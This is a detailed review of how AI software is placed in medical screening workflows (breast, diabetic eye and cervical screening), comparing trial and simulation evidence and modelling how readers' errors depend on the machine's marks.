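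The reviewers completed 63% of their reviews within 30 seconds. They based over half of their dismissals on seeing no change in the area since an earlier mammogram. With a stricter operating point, they would have had 896 cases to review instead of 1,345 and would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers.

The savings in work, by contrast, come from simulation. In the main version, the AI's opinion replaced the second reader's only when the AI and the first reader both saw nothing suspicious. A second person read all the other examinations. De Vries and colleagues call this triage, although the AI is an independent reader whose opinion counts only in some cases. The table compares each position of the AI with ordinary screening and assumes one person does each extra review.

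| | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as additional reader (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI as second reader when it and the first reader see nothing (simulated) | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both together | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The effects of the two positions add up almost exactly, because the AI does a separate job in each. As an additional reader, it finds cancers but creates work. As a limited second reader, it saves work and spares about 60 healthy women a recall, but it cannot find a cancer that both people missed. A service that wants both benefits could use the same software in both positions, with a different operating point for each.

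No cancers were lost in the simulated part, but it included only 106, so the true loss could be as high as about 3%. A more aggressive version also let the AI replace the second reader when the AI and the first reader both recommended recall. With a stricter operating point, this version saved 44% of readings and missed one cancer.

The AI's position in the workflow also affects how much a technical failure disrupts screening. In Aberdeen, a coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. All of them still had two human readers, and the service's cancer detection and recall rates were much the same with and without the error. If the AI had been replacing readers, staff would have had to notice the gap and find people to do nearly 5,000 extra readings.

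### Comparing the pooled results

The review by Sossavi and colleagues, which covers 13 studies and about 1.03 million examinations, gives a different impression from the Danish and Australian simulations. The ratios below compare screening with AI to screening without it, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Position of the AI | Studies | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
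| Independent reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Triage | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Concurrent aid | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

Triage seems the safest choice here because it lowers recalls without losing cancers, but ratios close to 1 are partly a result of the study design. Sossavi and colleagues explain that each triage study set its cut-off to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity. MASAI, at 1.20, is the only clear exception. The category also combines workflows in which AI clears low-scoring cases, workflows in which it decides both the lowest- and highest-scoring cases, and MASAI, in which a person reads every case.

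Results vary even more when the AI is an independent reader. One study recalled every woman whom either the person or the AI flagged, which raised recalls by 90%. In an Australian study that used arbitration instead, arbitration rose by 305% at one operating point and by 113% at a stricter one. The review lists a 21% fall in arbitration for the Stockholm trial, but the trial's own counts show a 21% rise. That trial is the only prospective study in this group, so a reader of the review could wrongly conclude that real services avoid the extra arbitration seen in simulations.

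Comparisons within one dataset avoid some of these problems. In a Swedish simulation included in the review, the same software was used at two different points in the workflow for 14,772 tomosynthesis examinations. Ordinary double reading had found 127 cancers and recalled 3.6% of the women. Using the software to clear low-scoring examinations before human reading would have found 121 of those cancers and recalled 2.8% of the women. Using it in place of one reader would have found 120 and recalled 3.8%. The software's place in the workflow greatly affected how many healthy women were recalled, with almost no difference in the number of cancers found.

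The largest gains come from letting AI decide the examinations it rates as lowest and highest risk. Sossavi and colleagues cite a simulation with nearly 1.9 million British, German and Swedish examinations, in which this arrangement raised cancer detection by 8.3% and cut workload by 84%. However, it also has the least evidence from live use, and simulations tend to overstate its benefits.

### What the simulations assume

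A simulation can show which women the AI would have flagged, but not what further tests would have found in those who never had them. Simulations usually count an AI recall as a success if the woman was diagnosed with cancer at any time during follow-up, even if the AI marked the wrong place or tests could not yet have confirmed the cancer. This rule favours automatic recall most, because no arbitrator can reject the flag. In Aberdeen, where people could reject flags and recalled women had further tests, 1,345 flags led to 11 cancer diagnoses.

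The same records can also bias the comparison against AI. In all three Danish arrangements, the workflow recalled fewer of the cancers originally found at screening and more of the interval cancers. As in the London study, the original screening had found every cancer in the first group, so a new workflow could miss some of them but could not add any.

Arbitration is another weak point. When the AI created a disagreement that had not occurred in the original screening, the Danish and Australian researchers simulated the arbitrator's decision, using the accuracy of past arbitrators. In Victoria, arbitrators had recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer and cleared 56.3% of those without. The simulation applied these percentages to every case, regardless of whether a person or the AI had flagged it or how faint the cancer was.

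London's arbitrators were much stricter, overruling the AI on about three-quarters of the women it flagged who were later diagnosed with cancer. The Victorian figures suggest that if arbitrators recalled fewer than about 83% of the cancers that only the AI had flagged, replacing a reader with the AI would find fewer cancers than ordinary screening. If they recalled 50%, sensitivity would be about 74% instead of 82.3%. The real figure could be above or below 83%, because a second person had spotted many of these cancers at the time, and London's arbitrators seldom dismissed cancers of that kind.

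In all three versions of the simulated response to AI, people either kept their opinion or moved towards the AI's. The simulations do not cover people who become more sceptical of a flag because software raised it. The claim that replacing a reader is robust therefore holds for arbitrators who trust the AI too much, but not for those who trust it too little.

Reusing old decisions, as Sharma and colleagues did, causes the opposite error. Sossavi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which retrospective arbitration underestimated the effect of AI on both cancer detection and recall. Simulations of the same workflow can err in opposite directions, depending on how researchers fill in the missing arbitrations.

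Simulations also assume that people read as well as before when their caseload changes. The Australian researchers did not model how readers might be affected when cancer is more common among the examinations they read, and de Vries and colleagues assumed that a lighter workload would not affect accuracy. Taking part in a study may also change how people read. During the Aberdeen study, ordinary double reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in earlier data from the same site, and recalled fewer women. The readers knew about the study, but pandemic delays to screening or ordinary variation could also explain the rise.

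### A randomised comparison of two positions

Elhakim, quoted in RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography*, calls prospective studies "crucial" for turning the simulated arrangements into practical ones. The British trial EDITH will test two of these arrangements side by side but has no results yet. *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (The Cancer Letter, 2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment had begun. Cambridgeshire was the first area to start, according to Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026).

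The ISRCTN registry entry *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes a trial planned for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre uses one AI system, chosen at random, and runs all three arms of the trial. The arm for each clinic day is also chosen at random.

- In the control arm, two people read each examination.
- In the second arm, AI replaces the second reader.
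- In the third arm, one person reads examinations with low AI scores and two people read those with high scores. The readers know the AI's result, and the highest scores always go to arbitration.

Because people arbitrate disagreements in every arm, the trial can measure what readers and arbitrators do with the AI in each position. Recalled women will also have follow-up tests. The trial cannot separate the effect of triage from the effect of showing people the score, because the third arm combines them, as MASAI did.

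If the software cannot read a woman's images, two people will read them, and she will still be counted in the arm to which she was assigned. The results will therefore describe a whole service, unlike those from London and Aberdeen, which left these women out. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), a centre may run AI alongside two human readers for a short period before its results start to count.

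The researchers will compare each AI arm with the control arm. They treat finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, and up to two extra recalls per 1,000 as acceptable. They will also record arbitrations, reading workload, cost and how often the AI fails. Towards the end of the trial, a separate study will run the competing AI systems on stored mammograms from the trial to find out which works best with each make of X-ray machine.

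Enrolment should continue until November 2028. The main analysis, at the end of the four-year trial, will cover only cancers found at screening and women recalled. Counting interval cancers will take more than three further years of follow-up, so EDITH cannot show before the end of 2031 which position leaves the fewest cancers undetected.

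## Diabetic eye screening and cervical screening

Since 2011, Scotland has let software clear retinal photographs without a person reading them. Researchers have tested this arrangement in breast screening mostly through simulations. It suits diabetic eye screening because people already grade the images in stages. Cervical screening uses another workflow, in which a machine chooses the parts of a slide that a person examines.

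### Grading in tiers

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness but usually causes no symptoms early on, when treatment works best. The English screening programme invites people with diabetes aged 12 or over to have both eyes photographed every one or two years.

Graders rate retinopathy from R0 (none) through R1 (mild) and R2 (more severe) to R3, in which fragile new blood vessels grow and may bleed. They add M1 if the disease affects the macula, the part of the retina responsible for fine vision. R2, R3 and M1 are "referable", meaning the person needs closer monitoring or hospital care. Everyone else with readable images returns to routine screening.

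*Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) describes how up to three people decide this grade.

1. A primary grader judges every set of images. Nine in ten of the people graded R0 return to routine screening without a second opinion.
2. A secondary grader, who does not see the first grade, judges the cases with signs of disease and a random tenth of those graded R0.
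3. If the two disagree, an arbitration grader who can see both grades settles the case.

Images graded R3 or unreadable go straight to a grader who decides on referral, according to the UK National Screening Committee's evidence review *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026).

In breast screening, the second reader can flag a cancer that the first reader missed. But in English eye screening, someone whom the primary grader wrongly grades R0 has only a one-in-ten chance of a second look. The programme limits this risk by sending a second grader every case in which the primary grader finds any retinopathy, even mild disease that needs no referral. The second grader therefore still sees cases in which the primary grader mistook severe disease for mild.

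### Filter, primary grader or final decision-maker

Software can work as a filter before the primary grader, replace the primary grader, or make the final decision and send people directly to a specialist. A filter acts like the gate in breast screening, so the programme refers only people whom both the software and the graders judge positive. The programme can tolerate many false alarms from a filter because the graders later remove most of them. When the software makes the final decision, nobody removes its false alarms, and the workflow has the software's own sensitivity and specificity. A filter's misses are as final as an autonomous system's, except for the few found by a random check of cleared cases.

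Replacing the primary grader with software makes the secondary grader's decision more important. In the workflow that Macdonald and colleagues outline, a secondary grader who sees nothing referable in a flagged case can return the person to routine screening without a further opinion. Today the case would go to arbitration if the primary grader had reported referable disease. Macdonald and colleagues also warn that graders may lean towards the software's opinion if they can see it, so a system with many false alarms could lower the graders' specificity too.

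### Eight systems and 201,438 screenings

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on images from the screening programme in north-east London. The manufacturers had not trained their software on these images and could not see the human grades. The researchers counted a result as positive if the system reported any retinopathy or could not assess the images, since either would send the case to a person. They took the final human grade as correct.

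| System | Referable disease flagged | R3 flagged | R0 flagged | All screenings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
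| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |

EyeArt and DRISTi would have left people almost the same amount of work, but DRISTi missed 12.8% of referable disease and EyeArt 1.8%. Most of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with signs at the macula. This group made up 76% of all referable cases and about 97% of those that MONA missed. Among 18,887 referable cases in people with good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that the programme had referred urgently.

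Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as primary graders on R2 and R3. For R3, they compare the systems' 95.8–99.5% with the 95.8% of cases that primary graders marked as referable. But primary graders send on every case with signs of retinopathy, and they reported some retinopathy in 98.4% of the R3 cases. Compared with that figure, which is the relevant one for a filter, five of the eight systems did worse than the primary graders.

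The comparison also favours the primary graders, as Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge. If a primary grader missed disease and nobody checked the case, the final grade was R0. The study then counted the grader as right and any system that had detected the disease as wrong.

Both human graders and software were less sensitive in older patients. Primary graders marked active R3 as referable in every patient under 30 but in only 88.5% of those aged 75 or over, and MONA's sensitivity for referable disease fell from 90.2% to 76.2% between the same age groups. Cataracts and small pupils make older people's images harder to judge.

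### What each position would save

The table uses the London counts to make a rough comparison of EyeArt in two positions. It assumes that human graders agree with the final grade and still check a tenth of the cleared cases, and it leaves out arbitration.

| Gradings per 1,000 screenings | People only | AI as filter | AI as primary grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary grader | 1,000 | 536 | – |
| Next grader | 411 | 338 | 536 |
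| Total | 1,411 | 874 | 536 |

Replacing the primary grader reduces the number of gradings by 62%, compared with 38% for the filter, but it gives the next grader 30% more cases. If EyeArt made the final decision at this setting, it would refer 485 people per 1,000, although only about 150 have referable disease or unreadable images. Six of the eight systems have a second setting that responds only to more severe disease and would be better suited to making the final decision.

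A service would learn more from the random check in diabetic eye screening than from a similar audit in breast screening, because referable retinopathy is much more common than breast cancer. EyeArt cleared about 104,000 of the London screenings, including roughly 440 with referable disease, so checking a tenth of the cleared screenings would find about 44 of those cases. But only about 12 of the cleared cases were R3, and the check would probably find one of them.

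The committee's review judged three systems, EyeArt, Eyecheckup AI and NEC, to be about as sensitive to referable disease as human graders, across age and ethnic groups. All three are among the four systems that flagged the most cases. The review found no study that had replaced the primary grader with such software and compared the final grades with those from an all-human pathway. It recommends a trial in live services, with the software as either a filter or the primary grader, and more checks at first on the cases it clears. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026) confirms that in May 2026 the committee did not yet recommend automated grading and invited comments on the review until 3 August.

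### Scotland's autograder

Scotland's software, iGradingM, passes an image to human graders if it detects any retinopathy or cannot read the image. Up to three levels of graders then judge it. Macdonald and colleagues describe iGradingM as rules-based, meaning that programmers specified how it should classify an image, but it is described as machine learning in the committee's review.

In the review, iGradingM is less sensitive than human graders to retinopathy of any grade. Lower sensitivity matters less here than in cancer screening, because mild retinopathy alone does not require referral and the programme will photograph the person again within a year or two. Missing severe disease would be far more serious. The review found no study, from Scotland or elsewhere, of whether having software grade the images first affects how many people lose their sight.

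Newer software might miss fewer cases. A 2026 article in Retinal Physician describes a deep-learning system that researchers tested on 11 years of Scottish records. The system detected 96.6% of cases with visible retinopathy and would have left about 44% of the screenings for people to grade.

### Re-reading only the positive results

In the United States, a device called IDx-DR can make the screening decision in a primary care clinic without a specialist. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) studied it at seven clinics near San Francisco. The study compared the device's results with later in-person examinations, then calculated what would have happened if an experienced retina specialist had re-read every positive result before referral.

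| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.5% | 60.3% |
| Specialists' agreed reading of the photographs | 69.5% | 96.9% |
| AI, then a specialist re-reads the positives | 95.5% | 98.2% |

The AI figures come from only 80 screenings. The percentages imply that the AI flagged 21 of 22 people with disease and 23 of 58 without it. The specialist kept all 21 correct flags and rejected 22 of the 23 false ones.

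Re-reading positives can remove people from the referral list but cannot add anyone, so sensitivity could only stay the same or fall, and specificity could only stay the same or rise. The specialist never saw the images of the one person with disease whom the AI had cleared. If the specialist had rejected five of the 21 correct flags, sensitivity would have dropped to 73%. Such a loss is plausible because, elsewhere in the study, the specialists' agreed reading classed as negative five cases that both the AI and the in-person examination had found positive.

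Having the AI filter images first cannot by itself explain why the hybrid was much more sensitive than specialists alone, because filtering does not help people find more disease in the images that remain. The specialists' figures come from a different but overlapping group of 122 screenings, and the re-reader was the most experienced specialist. Either difference could explain the gap, as could readers looking more carefully at images the AI has flagged.

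The choice of patients probably also makes the AI's sensitivity look higher than it is. Most of those examined in person went because the AI result was positive or the images were unreadable, so disease in people the AI had cleared was less likely to be found.

Re-reading also helped with images the AI could not read. The clinics did not use drops to widen patients' pupils, and the AI could not assess 36.5% of screenings. A specialist could interpret 88% of those, which would spare many people a visit to an ophthalmologist.

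An autonomous system can give a result during an ordinary clinic visit, so it can find disease that a more accurate examination elsewhere would miss because the patient did not attend. Sensitivity among people screened does not capture this advantage. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider.

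### When doctors see the proposal first

The University Hospital of Navarre in Spain developed its own software, NaIA-RD, and has used it since July 2020. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2024), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence*, describe how four specially trained general practitioners grade the retinal photographs. Before looking at the images, the doctor sees whether the software proposes a referral. An ophthalmologist then reviews the referred images and decides who needs an eye examination.

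The doctors accepted at least 94.6% of the "do not refer" proposals, but their response to "refer" proposals varied widely.

| Doctor | "Refer" proposals accepted | Patients referred | Patients given an eye examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 86.6% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

These doctors graded random cases from the same population, so their referral rates can be compared. For every 100 patients, Doctor 3 referred about 23 more than Doctor 1, and the ophthalmologists arranged examinations for nine or ten more of Doctor 3's patients. So about four in ten of the extra referrals led to an examination. Doctor 1, who graded almost half of all the patients, probably failed to refer many people who needed an examination.

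A second check supports the same conclusion. An ophthalmologist reviewed 328 cases in which a doctor had rejected a "refer" proposal and classed 93% as referable. But the researchers had selected cases in which the doctor had noted mild retinopathy, so the share could be lower where the doctor had seen no disease.

Pinto and colleagues argue that NaIA-RD could do the first stage alone. The number of times a person has to view a case would fall by a factor of 4.27, but the ophthalmologists would receive 1.84 times as many referrals. The argument for safety is that none of the patients whom the doctors referred against the software's advice had sight-threatening disease. The doctors overrode "do not refer" for only 180 of 22,962 patients, and the ophthalmologists found no retinopathy in 150 of those.

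This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the doctors had already seen the software's proposal. If a "do not refer" proposal made them less likely to notice disease, they would have missed the same cases as the software without anyone knowing. A better test would be to have someone grade a random sample of cleared cases without seeing the proposal.

The software may still have improved the programme. Between 2018–19 and 2022–23, the share of patients given an eye examination rose from 3.1% to 4.7%, although the doctors referred 13% fewer patients. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could explain the rise.

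### Double reading of retinal photographs

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, tested AI as one of two readers with arbitration, a workflow closer to breast screening. They used 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul, which three retina specialists had already read independently. The AI came from VUNO, which employs two of the researchers. If the AI and one specialist disagreed, another specialist's recorded opinion settled the case, so the result was always the majority vote of the AI and two specialists.

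The table gives the sensitivity of each workflow for diabetic retinopathy and two other eye diseases. The ranges cover the three possible pairs of specialists.

| | Three specialists | AI and two specialists | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% | 93.1% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% | 92.9% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% | 99.4% |

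The workflow with AI needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per image instead of 2.00 to 2.10. Its specificity was at least 99.9% for diabetic retinopathy and vein occlusion, and at least 97.8% for macular degeneration.

Arbitration corrected the AI's false alarms much more often than its misses. For diabetic retinopathy, it corrected 65 to 70 of 72 false alarms but only 17 to 20 of 37 misses. Arbitration corrected an error only when both specialists disagreed with the AI. The specialists rarely made the same false alarms, but in about half of the cases the AI missed, at least one of them had missed the disease too. The specialists' majority found 97.4% of diabetic retinopathy overall, so the cases the AI missed must have been unusually hard for people as well.

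For macular degeneration, the effect of AI on sensitivity depended on which specialists worked with it. One specialist diagnosed the disease in 17.4% of images and another in 7.8%, while the true figure was 14.2%. The AI raised sensitivity for both pairs that included the first specialist, but not for the pair without that specialist, because two readers who were reluctant to diagnose the disease often outvoted the AI when it was correct.

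Baek and colleagues based the correct answers partly on the same three specialists' readings, which favours the all-human workflow. The specialists also never saw the AI's results, so the simulation cannot show whether arbitrators would reject correct AI flags, as doctors did in Navarre, or follow wrong ones.

### A machine that chooses what a person sees

Cervical screening looks for abnormal cells that could develop into cancer. Traditionally, a screener searches the whole slide under a microscope. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested a machine that selected areas of the slide for the screener to examine. The trial randomly assigned women aged 25 to 64 in Manchester to have their slide read either manually only or by both methods.

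Reading with the machine was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for CIN2+ (moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer), so it would find about 92 cases for every 100 found manually. Specificity rose only slightly. LabMedica's *Manual cytology preferred to automatic method* reports that the machine raised productivity by 60–80%, but the researchers advised against using it for primary screening. The screeners preferred manual reading because they found the assisted work monotonous.

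This machine also acts as a filter, but it selects areas within each slide for a screener to read. Sensitivity is the share of affected women for whom the machine selects an area with abnormal cells, multiplied by the share of those women whose abnormal cells the screener recognises. A screener reads every woman's slide but may not see abnormal cells outside the selected areas. A check like England's on cleared eye images would not find these cells unless someone searched the whole slide again.

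Both methods were used on the same slides, so differences between the women cannot explain the lower sensitivity. But the 8% figure alone does not show whether the machine selected the wrong areas or the screeners overlooked abnormal cells in the right ones. Better software would mainly solve the first problem, while monotonous work could contribute to the second.

The machine was less sensitive than manual reading, but it saved labour. The economic analysis in *MAVARIC* found that manual reading was more cost-effective only if the health service was willing to pay £2,500 for each additional case of CIN2+ detected.

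## A model of human error that depends on the machine

The formulas for two independent readings do not cover a person whose errors depend on what the machine shows. In 2003, Strigini and colleagues modelled this situation for one reader who uses the older computer-aided detection (CAD) software to examine a woman who has cancer. The machine counts as wrong if it leaves the cancer unmarked, even if it marks something else.

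### The simpler model they rejected

Readers were supposed to examine the images first and look at the CAD marks afterwards. If they do, finding a cancer takes two steps. Either the reader or the machine has to detect it, and the reader then has to judge that it needs further tests. Let *a* be the probability that the machine leaves the cancer unmarked, *b* the probability that the reader overlooks it, and *c* the probability that the reader misjudges it once it has been detected. If these errors are independent:

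P(miss) = *a* × *b* + *c* × (1 − *a* × *b*)

With *a* at 10%, *b* at 20% and *c* at 10%, the reader misses 11.8% of cancers with the machine and 28% without it. In this model, the machine can never increase the share of cancers the reader misses.

Strigini and colleagues did not expect the reader's and the machine's errors to be independent, since a cancer that is hard for one to detect may also be hard for the other. They saw no way to measure *b* and *c* separately, because readers may not consciously detect first and judge second. They also doubted that a reader judges an area the same way whether or not the machine has marked it.

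Later work supports that last doubt. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) quotes a reader who was inclined to recall a woman but said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". A later handbook chapter, *Computer Aided Detection* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues), describes an analysis of 5,839 reading reports. Readers considered many areas both with and without the tool, but judged them more suspicious when it marked them.

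The reports came from the British CAD trial that Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed. Readers missed 24.7% of the cancers without the tool and 24.2% with it. The tool correctly marked the cancer in 314 of the 741 unaided misses, so the miss rate would have fallen to 14.3% if readers had acted on every correct mark and still caught every cancer they had found unaided.

The simpler model is still in use. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats a person and an AI as a system that fails only when both miss the same hazard, though it accepts that the benefit depends on the person acting on the AI's prompt. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) says that work on people and AI commonly assumes independence, and that this assumption can fail when the two share weaknesses.

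### Two miss rates for each class of cancer

The second model leaves out the separate steps. It uses only how often the reader misses a cancer when the machine is right and how often when it is wrong, for each class *x* of similar cases:

P(miss) = sum over *x* of p(*x*) × [P(reader misses, given machine right) + P(machine wrong) × t(*x*)]

- p(*x*) is the share of all cancers that belong to class *x*.
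- P(reader misses, given machine right) is the reader's miss rate on cancers in that class that the machine has marked.
- P(machine wrong) is the share of cancers in that class that it leaves unmarked.
- t(*x*) is the importance index, the reader's miss rate when the machine is wrong minus the miss rate when it is right.

The index is 0 if the reader does equally well whether the machine is right or wrong, and 1 if the reader finds the cancer exactly when the machine does. The model does not depend on why the two miss rates differ, so it can describe both a reader who trusts the machine too much and one who ignores it. The same equation works for false alarms in healthy women.

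The index does not measure how much the machine helps, because neither miss rate describes a reader working without the machine. Readers who ignore the marks completely have an index of 0, but the marks may still distract them. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues suggests that readers may also be less ready to recall a doubtful case on first viewing because they expect the marks to settle it. The index could also not reflect this effect.

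### Easy and difficult cancers

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented but realistic figures. In their example, the trial includes a larger share of difficult cancers than the reader would meet in practice.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine wrong | 7% | 41% |
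| Reader misses when machine is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when machine is wrong | 18% | 90% |
| Importance index | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The reader misses 14% + 7% × 0.04, or 14.3%, of the easy cancers and 40% + 41% × 0.50, or 60.5%, of the difficult ones. Weighting these rates by each class's share of the cancers gives a miss rate of 23.5% in the trial and 18.9% in the field. The two rates differ only because the mix of cancers differs, since the reader and the machine each perform the same on each class in both places.

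The next table shows what happens if the machine improves and the reader's two miss rates in each class stay the same.

| Machine | Misses in the trial | Misses in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| A tenth of the errors on easy cancers | 23.3% | 18.7% |
| A tenth of the errors on difficult cancers | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| No errors | 19.2% | 16.6% |

Improving the machine on easy cancers achieves almost nothing, although they make up 90% of cancers in the field. The machine was seldom wrong about them, and readers did nearly as well when it was wrong as when it was right. To calculate the gain from improving the machine on one class of cancers, we multiply the class's share of cancers by the fall in machine errors and by the importance index. In the field, the gain is 90% × 6.3% × 0.04, or 0.2 percentage points, for easy cancers and 10% × 36.9% × 0.50, or 1.8 points, for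 difficult ones.

Even with a perfect machine, the miss rate in the field would still be 16.6%, because readers miss some cancers that the machine marks correctly. These account for 88% of the original misses, and reducing them requires changing how people read or adding a reader who can find what the first one missed.

Averages over all cancers hide part of the machine's effect. In the field, the machine is wrong about 10.4% of cancers and the average importance index is 0.086. Multiplying these suggests that machine errors add 0.9 percentage points to the miss rate, but they actually add 2.3. The missing 1.4 points are the covariance between the machine's error rate and the importance index across classes. It is positive here because the machine fails most often on the cancers where its failure matters most to the reader. (This is not the covariance between two readers' misses.)

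Alberdi and colleagues therefore suggest in the handbook chapter that designers tune a tool to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss and accept lower sensitivity to other kinds. This might also reduce the number of false marks.

### Influence or hidden difficulty

A high importance index does not prove that the machine influences the reader. Suppose a class contains equal numbers of two kinds of cancer that nobody has told apart. The machine misses 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second. The reader ignores the machine and misses 10% of the first kind and 60% of the second.

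Across the whole class, the reader misses 52% of cancers when the machine is wrong and 28% when it is right, which gives an index of 0.24. The model would predict that a perfect machine lowers the miss rate from 35% to 28%, but it would actually change nothing. Strigini and colleagues therefore suggest that "coherence index" may be a better name, since t(*x*) shows how strongly the reader's results are correlated with the machine's, whatever the reason.

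The British trial shows how large this problem can be. Alberdi and colleagues took the decisions that readers made on the same cases with and without seeing the tool's output, and sorted both sets by whether the tool was right. For healthy women, the tool was right if it placed no marks.

| Reader errors | Tool right | Tool wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, tool's output shown | 12.4% | 59.4% | 47.0 points |
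| Cancers missed, output not shown | 14.0% | 57.1% | 43.1 points |
| Healthy women recalled, output shown | 9.7% | 20.0% | 10.3 points |
| Healthy women recalled, output not shown | 15.5% | 18.9% | 3.4 points |

For cancers, the gap was 0.47 when readers saw the tool's output and 0.43 when they did not, so most of it reflects cancers that were hard for both the readers and the tool. For healthy women, most of the gap appeared only when readers saw the output, mainly because they then recalled fewer women whose images the tool had not marked.

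The tool also had some influence on decisions about cancers. When it missed a cancer, 89 decisions were worse with the tool than without it and 73 were better. When it marked the cancer, 113 were worse and 147 were better. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a difference.

Correct marks were associated with a fall of only 1.6 percentage points in the miss rate for the cancers that received them. If the marks did no more for the other cancers, readers with a perfect tool would still miss about 23%, down from 24.2%. Taking the figures at face value would suggest a fall to 12.4%, but that would greatly exaggerate the value of a better tool by mistaking the difficulty of the cancers for the influence of the marks.

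Recent studies allow the same comparison for newer systems. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives results from seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how much higher the clinicians' error rate was on cases where the AI was wrong. It includes every kind of error, not only missed disease.

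| Task | Gap before seeing the AI | Gap after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 4 points | 14 points |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 38 points | 54 points |
| Spinal X-rays | 1 point | 3 points |
| Bleeding risk on bowel videos | 19 points | 35 points |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 39 points | 51 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | 12 points | 27 points |
| Growths in the large bowel | 34 points | 53 points |

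The gap in the first column can only reflect difficulty, because the clinicians had not yet seen the AI's answer. Once they had, the gap widened in all seven studies, as it would if the AI influenced them. The spinal X-ray study and the study of growths in the large bowel used real AI systems, and the others simulated one. For growths in the large bowel, the error rate fell from 14.0% to 5.5% where the AI was right and rose from 47.9% to 58.2% where it was wrong. The AI was right often enough for total errors to fall from 23% to 20%.

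Asking readers for a provisional answer before they see the AI's marks helps to separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the case. But it may also make readers less likely to follow the AI, so the result may not apply to a service that shows the marks from the start.

### Carrying the figures into a live service

A screening service can apply a trial's results by replacing the trial's mix of cancers with its own and keeping the other figures. This works only if each class of cancer means the same thing in both places. Strigini and colleagues give a sufficient condition: every case within a class has nearly the same probability of machine error and the same two probabilities of reader error.

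A live service must classify cancers by something it can estimate before it introduces the machine, such as breast density or the type of abnormality. It cannot use the share of readers who miss each cancer, as researchers did with the British trial. The handbook chapter calls for more research to find characteristics that predict the machine's effect well enough. It also proposes dividing readers into classes, because the same marks may help some readers and hinder others.

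The records have to include the position of the cancer, the machine's marks and the reason for recall. In the handbook chapter's analysis, about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer were due to an area without cancer. Counting these recalls as successes can make the reader seem to have found cancers that the machine left unmarked, which makes the importance index too low.

Estimating the index also takes many cancers. Among 1,000 cancers with the field mix in the example, 100 are difficult, and the machine is wrong about only 41 of those. With one reading of each case, an estimated index of 0.50 would have a margin of error of about 0.15.

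Adjusting the mix of cancers is not enough if people also read differently in the field, as the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

A much smaller effect could nearly cancel the field's apparent advantage. If readers in the field missed a quarter more of the correctly marked cancers in each class, and the importance indices stayed the same, the field miss rate in the example would be 23.1% instead of 18.9%, almost as high as in the trial.

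### When a better machine changes its users

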